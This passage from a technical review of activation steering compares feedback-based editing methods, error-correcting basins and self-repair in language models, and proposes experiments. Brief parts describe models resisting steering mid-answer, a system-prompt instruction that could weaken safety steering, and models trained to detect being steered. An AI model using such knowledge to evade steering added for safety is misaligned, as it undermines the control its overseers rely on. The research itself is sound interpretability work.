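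Nguyen, Pham and colleagues report that PID steering consistently outperforms the methods it extends. But in toxicity results from Skifstad and colleagues, adding the integral and derivative terms to Mean-AcT raised toxicity from 0.50% to 0.86% on Gemma-2-2B and lowered it only from 0.72% to 0.70% on Llama-3-8B. On Qwen-2.5-14B, Mean-AcT left the model slightly more toxic than no steering, with or without these terms.

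### The smallest edit into an allowed region

A-LQR steers activations toward an exact target value, so it also pulls back those that have gone past it. For many purposes, this correction is unnecessary. If the goal is to avoid toxic text, for example, a sentence that is more polite than the target doesn't need correcting.

*LiSeCo* (2024) replaces the exact target with an allowed region. A linear classifier at each layer estimates the probability that an activation has the desired property, and the user chooses the range of probabilities to accept. An activation inside the range gets no edit. For one that falls short, the edit is

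u = (b − w'z)w/(w'w)

where w is the classifier's weight vector and b is the reading at the edge of the region. This is the minimal-norm edit again, but only for activations that need one.

In the squared-paper example, with v = (0.6, 0.8) and a target of 3, the three kinds of edit differ as follows:

| Reading before the edit | Fixed vector | Exact target | Allowed region (3 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
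| 2 | add v | add v | add v |
| 3 | add v | nothing | nothing |
| 4 | add v | subtract v | nothing |

The last column comes closest to minimal intervention, because it leaves harmless deviations alone even along the target direction.

*Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models* (Michaelov, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) uses LiSeCo to choose the language a model writes in. Its argument for small edits is specific to this task. Some evidence suggests that models place sentences with the same meaning close together, whatever the language. If so, moving an English activation to the nearest point in the Spanish region should preserve its meaning.

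Eight models were given the beginning of a short story in one language and steered to write the last sentence in another. An answer counted as a success if it was in the right language, closer in meaning to a plausible ending than to an implausible one, and about as well formed as unsteered text. The test covered 12 language pairs among English, Spanish, Hindi and Chinese, with 1,512 stories per pair. LiSeCo did better than a difference-in-means vector on five models and worse on two (EuroLLM and Gemma 3), with no clear difference on the eighth.

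This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, because LiSeCo edited every layer and the fixed vector only one. Michaelov and colleagues had reason to do this, since each method worked best that way in a pilot study on a small Llama model. Feedback may even explain why LiSeCo worked best at every layer and the fixed vector at only one. A fixed vector added at ten layers accumulates in the residual stream, whereas LiSeCo stops editing once the activation is inside the region. That would be a practical advantage, but the main experiment can't separate it from the benefit of editing more layers.

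The size of the smallest edit also depends on the region the activation must reach. The setting that worked best for most models limited the classifier's probability for the wrong language to 10⁻⁸. For an activation on the classifier's dividing line, meeting that limit takes an edit more than eight times as long as reaching a 90% probability for the right language. Choosing the limit therefore amounts to choosing a steering strength, even though the edit is the shortest one that meets it.

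LiSeCo could steer EuroLLM into English from any of the other languages, but the only other switch that worked was from English into Spanish. Michaelov and colleagues suspect that the classifiers are the cause. A classifier can tell two languages apart using a direction that the model doesn't use to choose its output language, and moving the activation to the target along that direction doesn't change the language of the output.

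Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025), in *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, add a check for this kind of failure. Their method, MERA, trains a linear probe to predict how wrong the model's answer will be. If the predicted error is above a threshold, MERA makes the smallest edit that brings it down to the threshold. (One version of the formula in the paper takes a maximum where it needs a minimum, and would edit only the activations that are already fine.)

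MERA tests several candidate thresholds on separate examples and keeps only those whose improvement exceeds a margin for chance. If none does, MERA doesn't steer. The margin is √(ln(2K/δ)/(2N)) for K candidates, N examples and an error rate δ, which the paper sets at 1%. With 10 candidates and 250 examples, accuracy would have to rise by more than 12 points. This is a sensible safeguard, but it applies only to the task being corrected, so a threshold could pass the test and still damage an ability that nobody measured.

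### Deciding when to steer

An editor can also keep the steering vector fixed and use feedback only to decide which tokens receive it. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, do this with a classifier at each layer that estimates the probability p that a token's activation comes from undesired text. Their method, DSAS, then blends the two versions:

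new activation = (1 − p) × original + p × steered

For an added vector, this just multiplies the strength by p. The classifier needs little data. For toxicity, it was trained on 32 toxic sentences and 32 harmless ones, and the steering method used another 32 harmless sentences as its target.

One DSAS example steers a model away from bananas. An ordinary steering vector also damaged unrelated text. Given "Once upon a time", the model wrote about having to create an instance of a "User" class. With DSAS, it began a story about an old man with many children, even at twice the steering strength.

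The main experiment varied the strength of each method and measured toxicity, perplexity on Wikipedia text, and MMLU accuracy. The table shows the lowest toxicity percentage each method reached without raising perplexity by more than 5% or lowering MMLU accuracy by more than 3%. ITI makes a fixed edit perpendicular to a classifier's boundary.

| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
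|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| Difference in means | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| Difference in means with DSAS | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| ITI | 16.5 | 7.0 | 18.8 |
| ITI with DSAS | 11.8 | 3.2 | 13.8 |
| MERA | 13.2 | 4.6 | 15.3 |

DSAS improved both methods, and a third called LinEAS, on every model. This is much better evidence for feedback than the A-LQR tables, because the underlying steering method stays the same and every method has the same limits on harm.

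MERA, which is roughly a feedback version of ITI, beat ITI on all three models. But it did no better overall than a fixed difference-in-means vector, so choosing a better direction helped about as much as adding feedback.

The test is limited because neither Wikipedia text nor MMLU questions are toxic, so the classifier should mostly leave them unsteered. The results show that DSAS avoids needless steering, but not whether it does less damage to the sentences it does steer, such as an angry complaint that contains a fact worth keeping. A gate also depends on the accuracy of its classifier. The honesty method tested on Llama-3.3-70B also had a gate but still steered ordinary tokens.

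Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, hold more things equal. They fix the direction, the layer, the strength and the share of tokens to steer, so the methods differ only in which tokens they choose. One of their two methods, CFP, picks the tokens with the lowest target readings. The other, CLABS, steers a token with probability

p = p₀ + κ_p × (present shortfall) + κ_i × (running average of recent shortfalls)

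This is a PID controller without the derivative term, applied token by token to the answer. A single stray word barely changes the running average, but a sentence that stays off target raises it, which increases the steering.

On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, they steered for less toxicity, more fear and more sadness. With few tokens to spend, both methods changed the behavior two to three times as much as choosing tokens at random. To measure harm, they applied the toxicity edit to Gemma 2 2B while it followed ordinary instructions, and had another model compare the answers with unsteered ones:

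| Tokens steered | Perplexity | Distinct word pairs | Preferred to unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | 0.91 | |
| Random half | 30.2 | 0.81 | 50.1% |
| Half chosen by CFP | 24.5 | 0.89 | 57.1% |
| Half chosen by CLABS | 23.9 | 0.90 | 56.2% |
| All | 41.2 | 0.68 | 43.2% |

With the same number of edits, feedback nearly eliminated the rise in perplexity. The memory in CLABS made little difference here, so most of the benefit comes from reading the current token. The match is slightly imperfect because Eshraghi and colleagues restore the activation's length and clamp its projection after each edit, so edits of the same nominal strength can move different tokens by different amounts.

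### Is it the feedback?

Prediction 3 compares edits with the same target effect, and none of the main comparisons quite meets that condition:

| Comparison | Same direction? | Same layers? | What the researchers held equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-LQR and ActAdd | No | No | Nothing; each tuned for the target |
| LiSeCo and difference in means | No | No | Nothing; each tuned for the target |
| DSAS and the same method without it | Yes | Yes | Limits on harm |
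| CFP or CLABS and random tokens | Yes | Yes | Strength and number of edits |

The best-controlled comparisons also favor feedback most consistently. A method that achieves more target effect for the same harm should usually also do less harm for the same target effect, because an editor can turn the strength down. So Prediction 3 is probably right that feedback helps decide whether to steer a given token, at least when many tokens don't need steering. There is much less evidence that feedback helps decide how far to move a token that does need it, and this evidence comes mainly from MERA's lead over ITI.

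Feedback may do less harm only because its edits are smaller in total. That would still support Prediction 3, which doesn't depend on why feedback does less harm, but it would not be evidence that feedback finds safer directions. The A-LQR results don't include edit lengths, so they can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

Eshraghi and colleagues did not test an obvious baseline, a weaker edit on every token. Steering half the tokens with edits of length 1 gives an average squared length of 0.5. Steering all of them with edits of length 0.5 gives the same average push but an average squared length of only 0.25. If harm grows with squared length, the weaker fixed edit starts with half the harm, and steering with feedback has to make up the difference through better selection of tokens. The full-strength edit on every token that they did test, which had a perplexity of 41.2, is a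 much easier baseline to beat.

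## How the model itself corrects an edit

As the Riccati example showed, a controller has little to correct when the layers themselves shrink deviations. A deviation that later layers will remove is nearly redundant, even if it looks large now. To tell which deviations are safe, an editor therefore has to know which ones the later layers will remove.

*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model's layers funnel activations toward regions that produce coherent text. This would explain why models often keep writing coherently after an edit as crude as adding a fixed vector. The paper compares the layers to a body whose build helps it move. A pair of legs with knees can walk down a slope without muscles, and a dead trout can swim upstream in turbulent water.

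### Self-repair

The earliest evidence that models correct edits came from removing parts of them. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues switched off one attention layer, and another layer compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports similar but incomplete compensation for many individual attention heads, across model sizes and families.

A model can compensate for an edit without any mechanism that detects damage. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes heads in GPT-2 Small that lower the score of a name that earlier heads have copied. Switching off the earlier heads also reduces this suppression, so the final score falls less than one would expect. Two such heads account for 39% of the self-repair in a name-completion task.

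Steering adds to the residual stream, so a study of how layers treat additions is more relevant. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that successive layers add. In five of seven model families, the cosine between neighboring layers' additions averaged about −0.2. Unrelated vectors would have a cosine very close to 0, and opposite vectors a cosine of −1, so each layer in these families tends to reverse part of what the previous one added. The pattern develops during pretraining, and GPT-2 and Phi models don't show it.

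Patrawala and colleagues also changed the size of one layer's addition before the next layer read it. Doubling it made the next layer oppose it more strongly. Removing it often made the next layer write in the same direction, which restored part of it.

They then used the Jacobian to find which directions the next layer corrects. If a small edit u enters a layer, the layer adds about Ju to it, where J is the Jacobian. The layer cancels the edit when Ju = −u and lengthens it by 50% when Ju = 0.5u. Where neighboring layers opposed each other, the next layer tended either to cancel the main directions of the earlier layer's addition or to lengthen them by about half. In other layers, it left most of these directions almost unchanged.

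A layer can erase one part of an addition and strengthen another. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer writes several possible interpretations of a token and the next removes those that don't fit the context, but they did not test this. They studied additions made by the model itself, and a steering vector may not lie in the same directions.

### Plateaus and basins

Another way to study correction is to move an activation gradually and see when the output changes. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved activations between pairs of prompts that differed only in the last word. As the activation moved from a sentence about a house that "was very" to one about a house that "was in", the output changed abruptly partway through and hardly at all before or after. Between a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust",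 the output changed at a fairly steady rate. The jumps became sharper with more training and in larger models.

The flat stretches are called activation plateaus. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus*, found that they build up gradually over the layers of GPT-2 Large. Holding the feedforward outputs fixed eliminated the plateaus, but holding the attention outputs fixed made little difference.

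Finlayson and colleagues examined the same behavior with circular paths. They took an activation x and a direction u of length 1 at right angles to it, and computed the points

point at angle θ = (length of x) × (cos θ × x̂ + sin θ × u)

where x̂ is x scaled to length 1. Every point on this circle has the same length as x. They passed the circle through one or more layers and measured how far the output moved for each small step in angle. Where the output moves slowly, the layers bring neighboring activations together, compared with the rest of the circle. Finlayson and colleagues call such a region an attracting basin.

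In Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B, activations from real text lay in these basins, and movement was fastest about 90 degrees away on either side. Turning an activation 90 degrees without changing its length takes an edit 1.4 times as long as the activation. A perpendicular edit one fifth as long as the activation, which is within the usual range for steering, turns it by only 11 degrees. If the edit's direction were random, the activation would stay well inside the basin.

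Finlayson and colleagues made synthetic activations to check whether real ones are special. They drew some from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, and made others by mixing coordinates from different real activations. Speeds along a circle through a single activation were much the same for real and synthetic activations. On circles through two activations, a fast region usually separated two real ones, while two synthetic ones tended to share a basin. The height of this barrier distinguished real pairs from synthetic pairs with a score of 0.94 to 0.996, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

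Real activations usually grow slightly in length at each layer, but the synthetic ones often shrank. After several layers, their growth approached that of real activations. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as the model moving the synthetic activations into more natural regions of activation space.

These results are a problem for methods that judge an edit by the covariance of ordinary activations, because a Gaussian sample matches that covariance and the layers still respond to it differently than to a real activation. The evidence that the layers correct an edit is less direct. Slow movement shows that they compress a region relative to its surroundings, but not that an edited activation returns to where it would have been. Some of the experiments removed the prompt and left only a marker for the start of the text, so attention had no context to restore anything from.

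### Steering from one basin to another

If the layers partly absorb edits that stay inside a basin, effective steering may have to move activations into another basin. Finlayson and colleagues found two basins along the refusal direction in Llama 3 8B Instruct, one for refusing and one for complying. In one demonstration, they edited only the first token of the answer to "Why is the sky blue?" The model refused, and the later, unedited tokens also fell in the refusal basin. Later tokens can therefore prolong an edit's effect as well as undo it.

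A more thorough test of the idea involved steering Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese. A fixed vector can stop short of the Chinese basin or overshoot it, so the method adjusts the steering strength for each token to move the activation to the slowest point of the neighboring basin. The table shows how often the model's top choice for the next token was Chinese or non-Chinese on 10,000 tokens of web text. The remaining choices were neutral, such as punctuation.

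| Steering strength | Non-Chinese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Plain difference in means | 18.7% | 58.6% |
| Best fixed strength | 8.2% | 74.8% |
| Set by the basin | 6.6% | 77.9% |
| Best possible for each token | 3.9% | 82.4% |

The method produced 19% fewer non-Chinese tokens (1.6 percentage points) and 4% more Chinese tokens (3.1 points) than the best fixed strength. The gains were smaller on Wikipedia text (0.6 and 1.0 points), and the fixed strength was tuned on text from the same source.

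Other feedback edits, which use ordinary classifiers, also improve on fixed ones, but Finlayson and colleagues compared theirs only with edits of fixed strength. Their result supports the idea that basins matter for steering, but it doesn't show that basins are a better guide than a simpler reading. Finlayson and colleagues also didn't measure whether the Chinese text made sense or whether the edits weakened the model's other abilities.

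### Recovery in the middle of an answer

A model reads its own earlier tokens, which gives it another chance to correct an edit. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain things such as how to calculate a probability, while steering every token toward an unrelated subject. They took the steering directions from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break activations into many features. For each feature, they set the steering strength so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 for relevance.

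While steered toward body positions, Llama-3.3-70B began its explanation of probability with standing, sitting and lying down. With the steering still on, it then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again, and its score rose from 0 to 75.

When steered, Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of responses and did better than its first attempt in 3.8%. The other models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, improved this way in less than 1% of responses. Without steering, no model restarted in any of 7,892 responses. McKenzie and colleagues can't say whether size, architecture or training explains the difference between models. They counted only explicit restarts, so they would have missed a model that returned to the question without saying so.

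To look for a mechanism, the researchers identified 26 features whose activity differed between answers paired with the right question and answers paired with the wrong one. Setting these features to zero reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% and successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%. Removing random features with similar activity did not reduce recoveries. About half of the 26 features were more active when the answer was on topic, so the set doesn't simply detect off-topic text. Removing either half reduced recoveries on a new set of questions.

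A restart might be triggered by signs of the edit in the activations, or just by the off-topic text. McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model the first 500 to 2,000 characters of an off-topic answer and let it continue. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. On the same questions, the steered model restarted in 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of those restarts improved the answer. Off-topic text is enough to trigger a restart, so restarts are not evidence that the model detects steering internally. The control doesn't rule out internal detection as an additional cause.

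It is harder to explain how the answer stays on topic after the restart. Recent on-topic text makes more on-topic text likely, so McKenzie and colleagues compared three kinds of steered text from 447 recovery episodes. The steered text scored 8.7 for relevance when it had no on-topic text to start from, 30.4 when it followed a clean on-topic passage as long as the model's correction, and 54.5 when it followed the model's own restart.

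This rules out the simplest explanation, that any on-topic passage of the same length would work as well. But the model's own phrasing may be a better prompt than a generic passage. There may also be a selection effect, because McKenzie and colleagues define a recovery as a restart that improves the answer. The natural corrections therefore seem to come from cases that had already succeeded, unlike the comparison passages.

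### Does harm have a threshold?

If later layers absorb small disturbances, harm need not grow with the square of an edit's length. Suppose they remove the first 2 units of any edit, and harm is the square of what remains:

| Length of edit | Harm with no correction | Harm after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 |
| 6 | 36 | 16 |

If the model corrects small edits, tests on edits of length 1 or 2 would find no harm, and a sensitivity matrix fitted to those tests would predict no harm at any length. Two harmless edits can also add up to a harmful one. If two people each add a vector of length 1.5 in the same direction, neither edit has an effect alone, but their combined length of 3 exceeds the limit of what the model can correct.

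Some steering results look like this. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), all 313 answers were coherent at strength 1, 63 at strength 3, and 4 at strength 5. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026) reports that Mistral 7B gave usable answers at every tested strength from −2.5 to 2.5 and none at −6, while Qwen 2.5 and Phi-3.5 Mini remained usable at all tested strengths.

But a sudden collapse in a score doesn't prove that there is a threshold inside the model. The first of these papers counts an answer as coherent if it scores above 50 out of 100, so even a steady decline can look sudden, and the paper says that its data do not establish a phase transition. The choice of test also matters. *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports that MMLU scores for Qwen2.5-7B barely changed while its writing became incoherent. An essay has hundreds of tokens where an error can occur,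 while a multiple-choice answer can depend on just one. If an edit had a 1% chance of causing an error at each token, a 300-token answer would have a 95% chance of containing at least one.

Average loss on ordinary text shows no safe range of steering strengths. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove for a simplified model that loss rises with the square of steering strength near zero. Their proof leaves out later layers, so it can't account for self-correction, but they found the same U-shaped curve in real models steered at a middle layer. At very high strengths the loss levels off, because the steering vector overwhelms the prompt and increasing the strength further changes little. *Why Steering Works* (2026) also models ability as declining smoothly, but it assumes this shape rather than deriving it from how the layers respond.

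The two pictures are compatible, because average harm can rise smoothly whether or not individual tokens have thresholds. Suppose an edit does no harm to a token until it reaches that token's limit, and the share of tokens with a limit below length a is a²/100. An edit of length 1 then harms 1% of tokens, length 2 harms 4%, and length 4 harms 16%. Average harm is exactly quadratic, even though each token is either unharmed or fully harmed. Janiak and colleagues' results suggest that whether a threshold appears depends on the change, since they found sharp jumps between dissimilar prompts but not between "mist" and "dust".

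### When the edit is wanted

A later layer receives only the sum of the original activation and the edit. It has no separate signal of the edit's purpose, so it may correct a useful edit as readily as a harmful one.

Self-correction by later layers can make side effects worse. If an editor needs a change of 1 in the target reading, and later layers remove the first 2 units of any change in that direction, the editor has to add 3. If the steering vector also carries an unwanted component half as long as the target component, that component grows from 0.5 to 1.5. Self-correction reduces side effects only if it removes more of the unwanted component than of the target.

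Patrawala and colleagues suggest that some steering needs extreme strengths, up to ten times a feature's highest natural value in earlier work, because later layers correct the edit. They found that a layer corrects the previous one less well once the previous layer's addition is more than doubled. This fits their explanation, but they did not test it by steering.

The usable range may also be narrower in larger models. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a forum post, describes an informal attempt to steer Gemma 3 models into saying that the caracara, a kind of falcon, is an owl. The smaller models gave the wrong answer while still solving simple coding problems, but the largest became incoherent before they gave it. The test used only the simplest kind of steering vector and five coding problems, and the post notes that a well-known fact may be unusually hard to override.

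In the experiments of McKenzie and colleagues, recovery during an answer was most common at intermediate steering strengths, because weak steering left little to correct and strong steering produced repetitive text. Telling Llama-3.3-70B to get back on track if it went off topic raised the restart rate from 7.4% to 31.7%. A similar instruction in a system prompt could therefore weaken steering added for safety.

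A model can detect an edit without resisting it. In *Steering Awareness* (2025), models fine-tuned to report when they were being steered did so with up to 95.5% success on new concepts, but they also became easier to steer on factual questions, by 4 to 25 percentage points.

### Is the correction selective?

An ideal controller would remove the disturbances that harm the task and leave the rest. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, provide the best evidence on whether a model's layers treat directions differently in this way. They rotated activations at an early layer and measured how much rotation it took to change the activation near the end of the model by a set amount. They compared directions for single concepts, such as wealth, gender or a language, with mixtures of two such directions.

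If a mixture contains amounts a and b of two directions, and each direction alone would need a₁ or b₁ to reach the set change, their model says that the mixture reaches it when

(a/a₁)^p + (b/b₁)^p = 1

Suppose each direction needs a length of 1 by itself. When p is 2, an even mixture also needs a length of 1, so the concepts have no special status. A sensitivity matrix describes this case. When p is larger, the mixture needs a greater length, which approaches 1.41 as p grows.

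The median p was 2.30 for concept directions and 2.19 for sparse autoencoder features. It was close to 2 for random directions, for directions of high variance, and for average differences between unrelated prompts. The average for concept directions was above 2 in all six models tested. This means the layers respond more to a single concept than to a mixture of the same length, but at p = 2.3 the mixture only has to be about 5% longer to get the same response. The true effect may be larger, because p was between 3 and 3.4 in a toy network whose features the researchers knew exactly, and it fell when they used slightly wrong directions.

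A concept direction may be irrelevant to the task. The gender direction represents gender whether the text is about a family or a chemical reaction, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did not examine which concepts mattered to their prompts. Their result looks more like noise filtering than control. A filter keeps whatever resembles a real feature and suppresses the rest, so it also keeps unwanted changes in real features. A controller working toward a goal would correct those changes first if they harmed the task.

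This kind of filtering would still help with steering by suppressing some of the random error in a steering vector. Filtering may also be one reason random directions had so little effect on the behaviors that Ong and colleagues measured. It would do less to suppress a side effect that is itself a recognizable concept, such as flattery or false confidence.

Recovery during an answer is closer to task-driven correction, because the question is still in the context and an off-topic answer doesn't address it. But McKenzie and colleagues steered only toward irrelevant subjects, and mostly toward concrete ones, because models struggle to recognize steering toward abstract ones as abnormal. They didn't test a harmless change, such as a different writing style, so we can't tell from their data whether the model would leave one uncorrected. The corrected explanation of probability still mentioned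 Snell's law, which is from optics.

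## Experiments that would test the account

Most experiments so far have tested whether a steering method works, not whether the minimal intervention principle predicts its side effects. Five designs would test the principle more directly. Researchers have already run parts of three: matched edits, restoration after an edit, and long generation. The other two, a variance split and a comparison of null components, come from movement research and are still only proposals for language models.

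### Matched edits (partly done)

Prediction 1 is that harm depends on the sensitivity-weighted displacement u'Mu rather than the length of the edit. The cleanest test compares two edits with the same length and target effect but very different values of u'Mu.

Such pairs are easy to make from the shortest edit s that produces the desired target reading and any vector n at right angles to the target direction v. The edits s + n and s − n have the same length and, for small edits, the same target effect, but their predicted harms differ by 4s'Mn.

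In an earlier example, the target depended on the first coordinate, another ability depended on the sum of both, and M included a small penalty on length. One pair in that example is:

| Edit | Length | Change in target | Change in other ability | Predicted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −0.91) | 1.35 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| (1, 0.91) | 1.35 | 1 | 1.91 | 3.83 |

If length determines harm, the two edits should do equal damage. If M does, the second should do about 20 times as much.

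The procedure for a real model would be:

1. Divide a long list of behaviors, such as the 67 that Ong and colleagues scored, into two groups with as little in common as possible.
2. For each behavior in the first group, train a linear probe r on unsteered text at a later layer.
3. For each prompt, compute the Jacobian J from the edited layer to the probes' layer, and add up J'rr'J over the probes to get M.
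4. Point n along the part of Ms that is at right angles to v, which makes the difference in predicted harm as large as possible.
5. Adjust both edits until their measured target effects match, keeping their lengths equal.
6. Score the second group of behaviors with each edit and with no edit.

A third edit, with n in a random direction, should do an intermediate amount of harm. The experiment also needs a purely random edit of the same length, to show that the target effect comes from the direction. Srivastav (2026) used this control in *Steering the Language Axis* when steering a small Qwen model from English to Chinese. The steering direction made 99.4% of the output characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random vector of the same length.

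Step 3 computes M separately for each prompt because averaging can hide important differences between prompts. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, averaged a sensitivity matrix over many positions in GPT-2 and used it to choose which directions to keep at a middle layer. This method did no better than keeping the directions with the highest variance, because each position has its own Jacobian.

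Matched pairs could also show whether the output is most sensitive to edits along high-variance directions. Aparin and Gaintseva's rotations suggested that it is, but Quemy found the opposite at the last layer of GPT-2. Edits of equal length changed the output by a KL divergence of 6.0 nats along the most sensitive directions, 0.56 along random ones and 0.12 along those with the highest variance. The answer may depend on the model, because at the last layer of Pythia and Qwen models, directions chosen by variance preserved predictions about as well as those chosen by their effect on the logits.

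*FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this design. It steered GPT-2 Small, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B from one verb form to another, such as from "run" to "runs". It computed the sensitivity matrix by carrying the last layer's matrix back through the Jacobian, which gives the J'MJ from the earlier section on shortest edits. It then compared edits that brought the new verb form to the same probability, measuring how much each changed the probabilities of unrelated tokens.

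Replacing the sensitivity matrix with the identity matrix raised this side effect by a median factor of 1.30 on GPT-2 Small, 1.79 on Llama and 2.45 on Qwen. The Llama and Qwen figures cover early and middle layers, and the difference was no longer significant in the deepest layers tested. Shorter edits are unlikely to explain the weighted edit's advantage, because each of its steps was the unweighted step plus a sideways component.

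This is good support for Prediction 1, but Wang and colleagues did not hold length equal, and they measured harm on the same next-token distribution they had used to compute the matrix. The full design would measure harm on other behaviors, in complete answers.

If the two edits in a pair did equal harm despite a large difference in u'Mu, that would count against the account. The experiment should cover several edit lengths, because later layers may absorb small edits whatever their direction. Any difference in harm should be large enough to detect. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that sensitivity varied by a factor of up to about 70 between directions. If harm varies as much, then by Kantorovich's inequality the shortest edit could be up to 18 times as harmful as the best one.

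### Variance split (a proposal)

This design adapts uncontrolled manifold analysis, which researchers still use to study human movement, for example in *Automated Curriculum Design for High-dimensional Human Motor Learning* (2026). The model answers many paraphrases of the same request, much as a person would repeat a reach. An ideal controller would reduce the variation that affects the answer and leave the rest alone.

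Suppose each of 100 questions has ten possible answers and 50 paraphrases. At every layer, the researcher trains a probe to predict the answer from the last token's activation. The probe depends on at most nine directions. The researcher then splits each activation's deviation from its question's average into the part along those directions and the remainder, and computes the variance per dimension of each part.

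Using the Jacobian from each layer to the output to find the relevant directions would hide any correction by later layers. By the chain rule, the Jacobian gives a small deviation the same effect on the output at every layer the deviation passes through. If later layers will remove the deviation, the Jacobian already includes the removal, so the deviation looks null from the start. In the theory's terms, the Jacobian corresponds to the cost-to-go, while a probe corresponds to the task cost because it measures what looks relevant at the current layer.

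If a probe detects a deviation but the Jacobian shows that it has almost no effect, either later layers correct it or the model never uses it. Probes on later layers can distinguish these cases, because a corrected deviation should disappear from their readings. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) describes how to use singular value decomposition to find the directions a Jacobian responds to, and checks the result by computing it on separate halves of the data.

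The ratio of the two variances could be badly misleading in some models. At the last layer of GPT-2, two of the 768 directions carry 90% of the variance but have almost no effect on predictions. Suppose the other 766 share the remaining 10% equally, and nine of them are relevant. The variance per dimension is then about ten times higher in the null directions than in the relevant ones, even without any correction. The ideal controller achieved the same ratio in the two-coordinate example. Researchers should therefore report the ratio with and without such high-variance directions, and repeat the analysis for random sets of nine directions.

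Paraphrases that produce the same answer will tend to have similar probe readings near the end of the model whatever the mechanism, so it is more informative to measure how deviations change between layers. The researcher can add deviations of equal length, some that would change the answer and some that wouldn't, and measure their size at each later layer. The account predicts that the deviations that would change the answer shrink more. Equal shrinkage would suggest a general filter, and no shrinkage would mean that the layers aren't acting as a controller.

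Any such split may not hold across tasks, since a model could have thousands of null directions for one question and hardly any for ordinary text. Quemy found that six models, with up to 7 billion parameters, needed 70% to 90% of their dimensions to keep perplexity within 5% of normal, but that six coordinates could predict a model's uncertainty fairly well.

### Null-component prediction (a proposal)

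Hennig and colleagues compared predictions about the monkeys' neural activity in dimensions that did not move the cursor. A researcher could make the same kind of comparison at the last layer of a language model, where the readout is known exactly.

The model answers the same questions in two formats, one with "yes" or "no" and the other with "A" or "B". In each format the reading is the difference between two logits, and every direction at right angles to it is null for that reading. The first format supplies the predictions and the second tests them, as in the monkey study, so that nobody fits a hypothesis to the data that judge it. The three hypotheses are:

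- *Minimal:* the null component stays close to one fixed baseline.
- *Uncontrolled:* it varies as it did in the first format, regardless of the reading.
- *Coupled:* it varies as it did in the first format when the reading was the same.

The researcher would compare each prediction with the observed distribution, and compare two halves of the observed data to find the lowest achievable error. The researcher would have to estimate the null directions from the readout, not from the spread of activations as Venkatesh and Kurapath did.

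The minimal intervention principle favors the uncontrolled hypothesis. The coupled one may well win, as it did in the monkeys. But that would describe the model's own activations and not show how to edit them, so the experiment needs a second part with three edits that have equal target effect. One is the shortest edit, which leaves the null component alone. Another is the shortest edit plus a natural variation, taken from the null component of a paraphrase. The third moves the null component to where it usually lies at the new reading:

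u = gΣv/(v'Σv)

Here g is again the gap in the reading, and Σ is the covariance matrix of ordinary activations. In an earlier example with variances of 9 and 1, the shortest edit was (5, 5). This formula gives (9, 1), which ranked first under the Mahalanobis rule. If the coupled edit does the least harm, leaving null directions untouched is bad advice, even though the target can be reached without changing them.

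Matching the target effect could be difficult, because natural-looking edits may be too weak. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, steered a Qwen model to put verbs in the past tense and a Llama model to translate into Spanish. The steering vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as long, respectively, as the typical difference between activations with and without the task. When the vectors were shrunk to that length, they had little effect. Shih and colleagues chose these two settings because steering worked well in them, so the figures may not be typical.

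### Restoration after an edit (partly done)

This design is the most direct test of which dimensions an editor should leave uncorrected. The researcher runs the model on the same tokens with and without an edit, then subtracts the unedited activations from the edited ones at each later layer to find the shift the edit caused. The researcher then restores all, some or none of the shift's non-target dimensions to their unedited values, and measures the target behavior and the side effects.

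It is hard to decide which part of the shift produces the target effect. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports that the shift points in a consistent direction at later layers but is nearly at right angles to the steering vectors trained for those layers. Keeping only the part along each layer's own steering vector would therefore remove most of the shift. The target effect might then vanish, which would seem to confirm Prediction 4 only because the researcher had kept the wrong direction.

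The direction to keep is J'v, where v is the target direction at the end of the model and J is the Jacobian from the present layer to the end. In the earlier example, adding 1 to x also raised y by 0.5, and the final behavior depended on x + y:

| What the editor keeps | Shift in (x, y) | Length | Target effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | (1, 0.5) | 1.12 | 1.5 |
| Only x | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
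| Only the part along (1, 1) | (0.75, 0.75) | 1.06 | 1.5 |

In the last row, restoring everything except the direction that matters loses none of the target effect. So for small edits, Prediction 4 fails if the editor keeps the right direction. The experiment would test whether the prediction holds for edits of ordinary size, where the Jacobian is less accurate.

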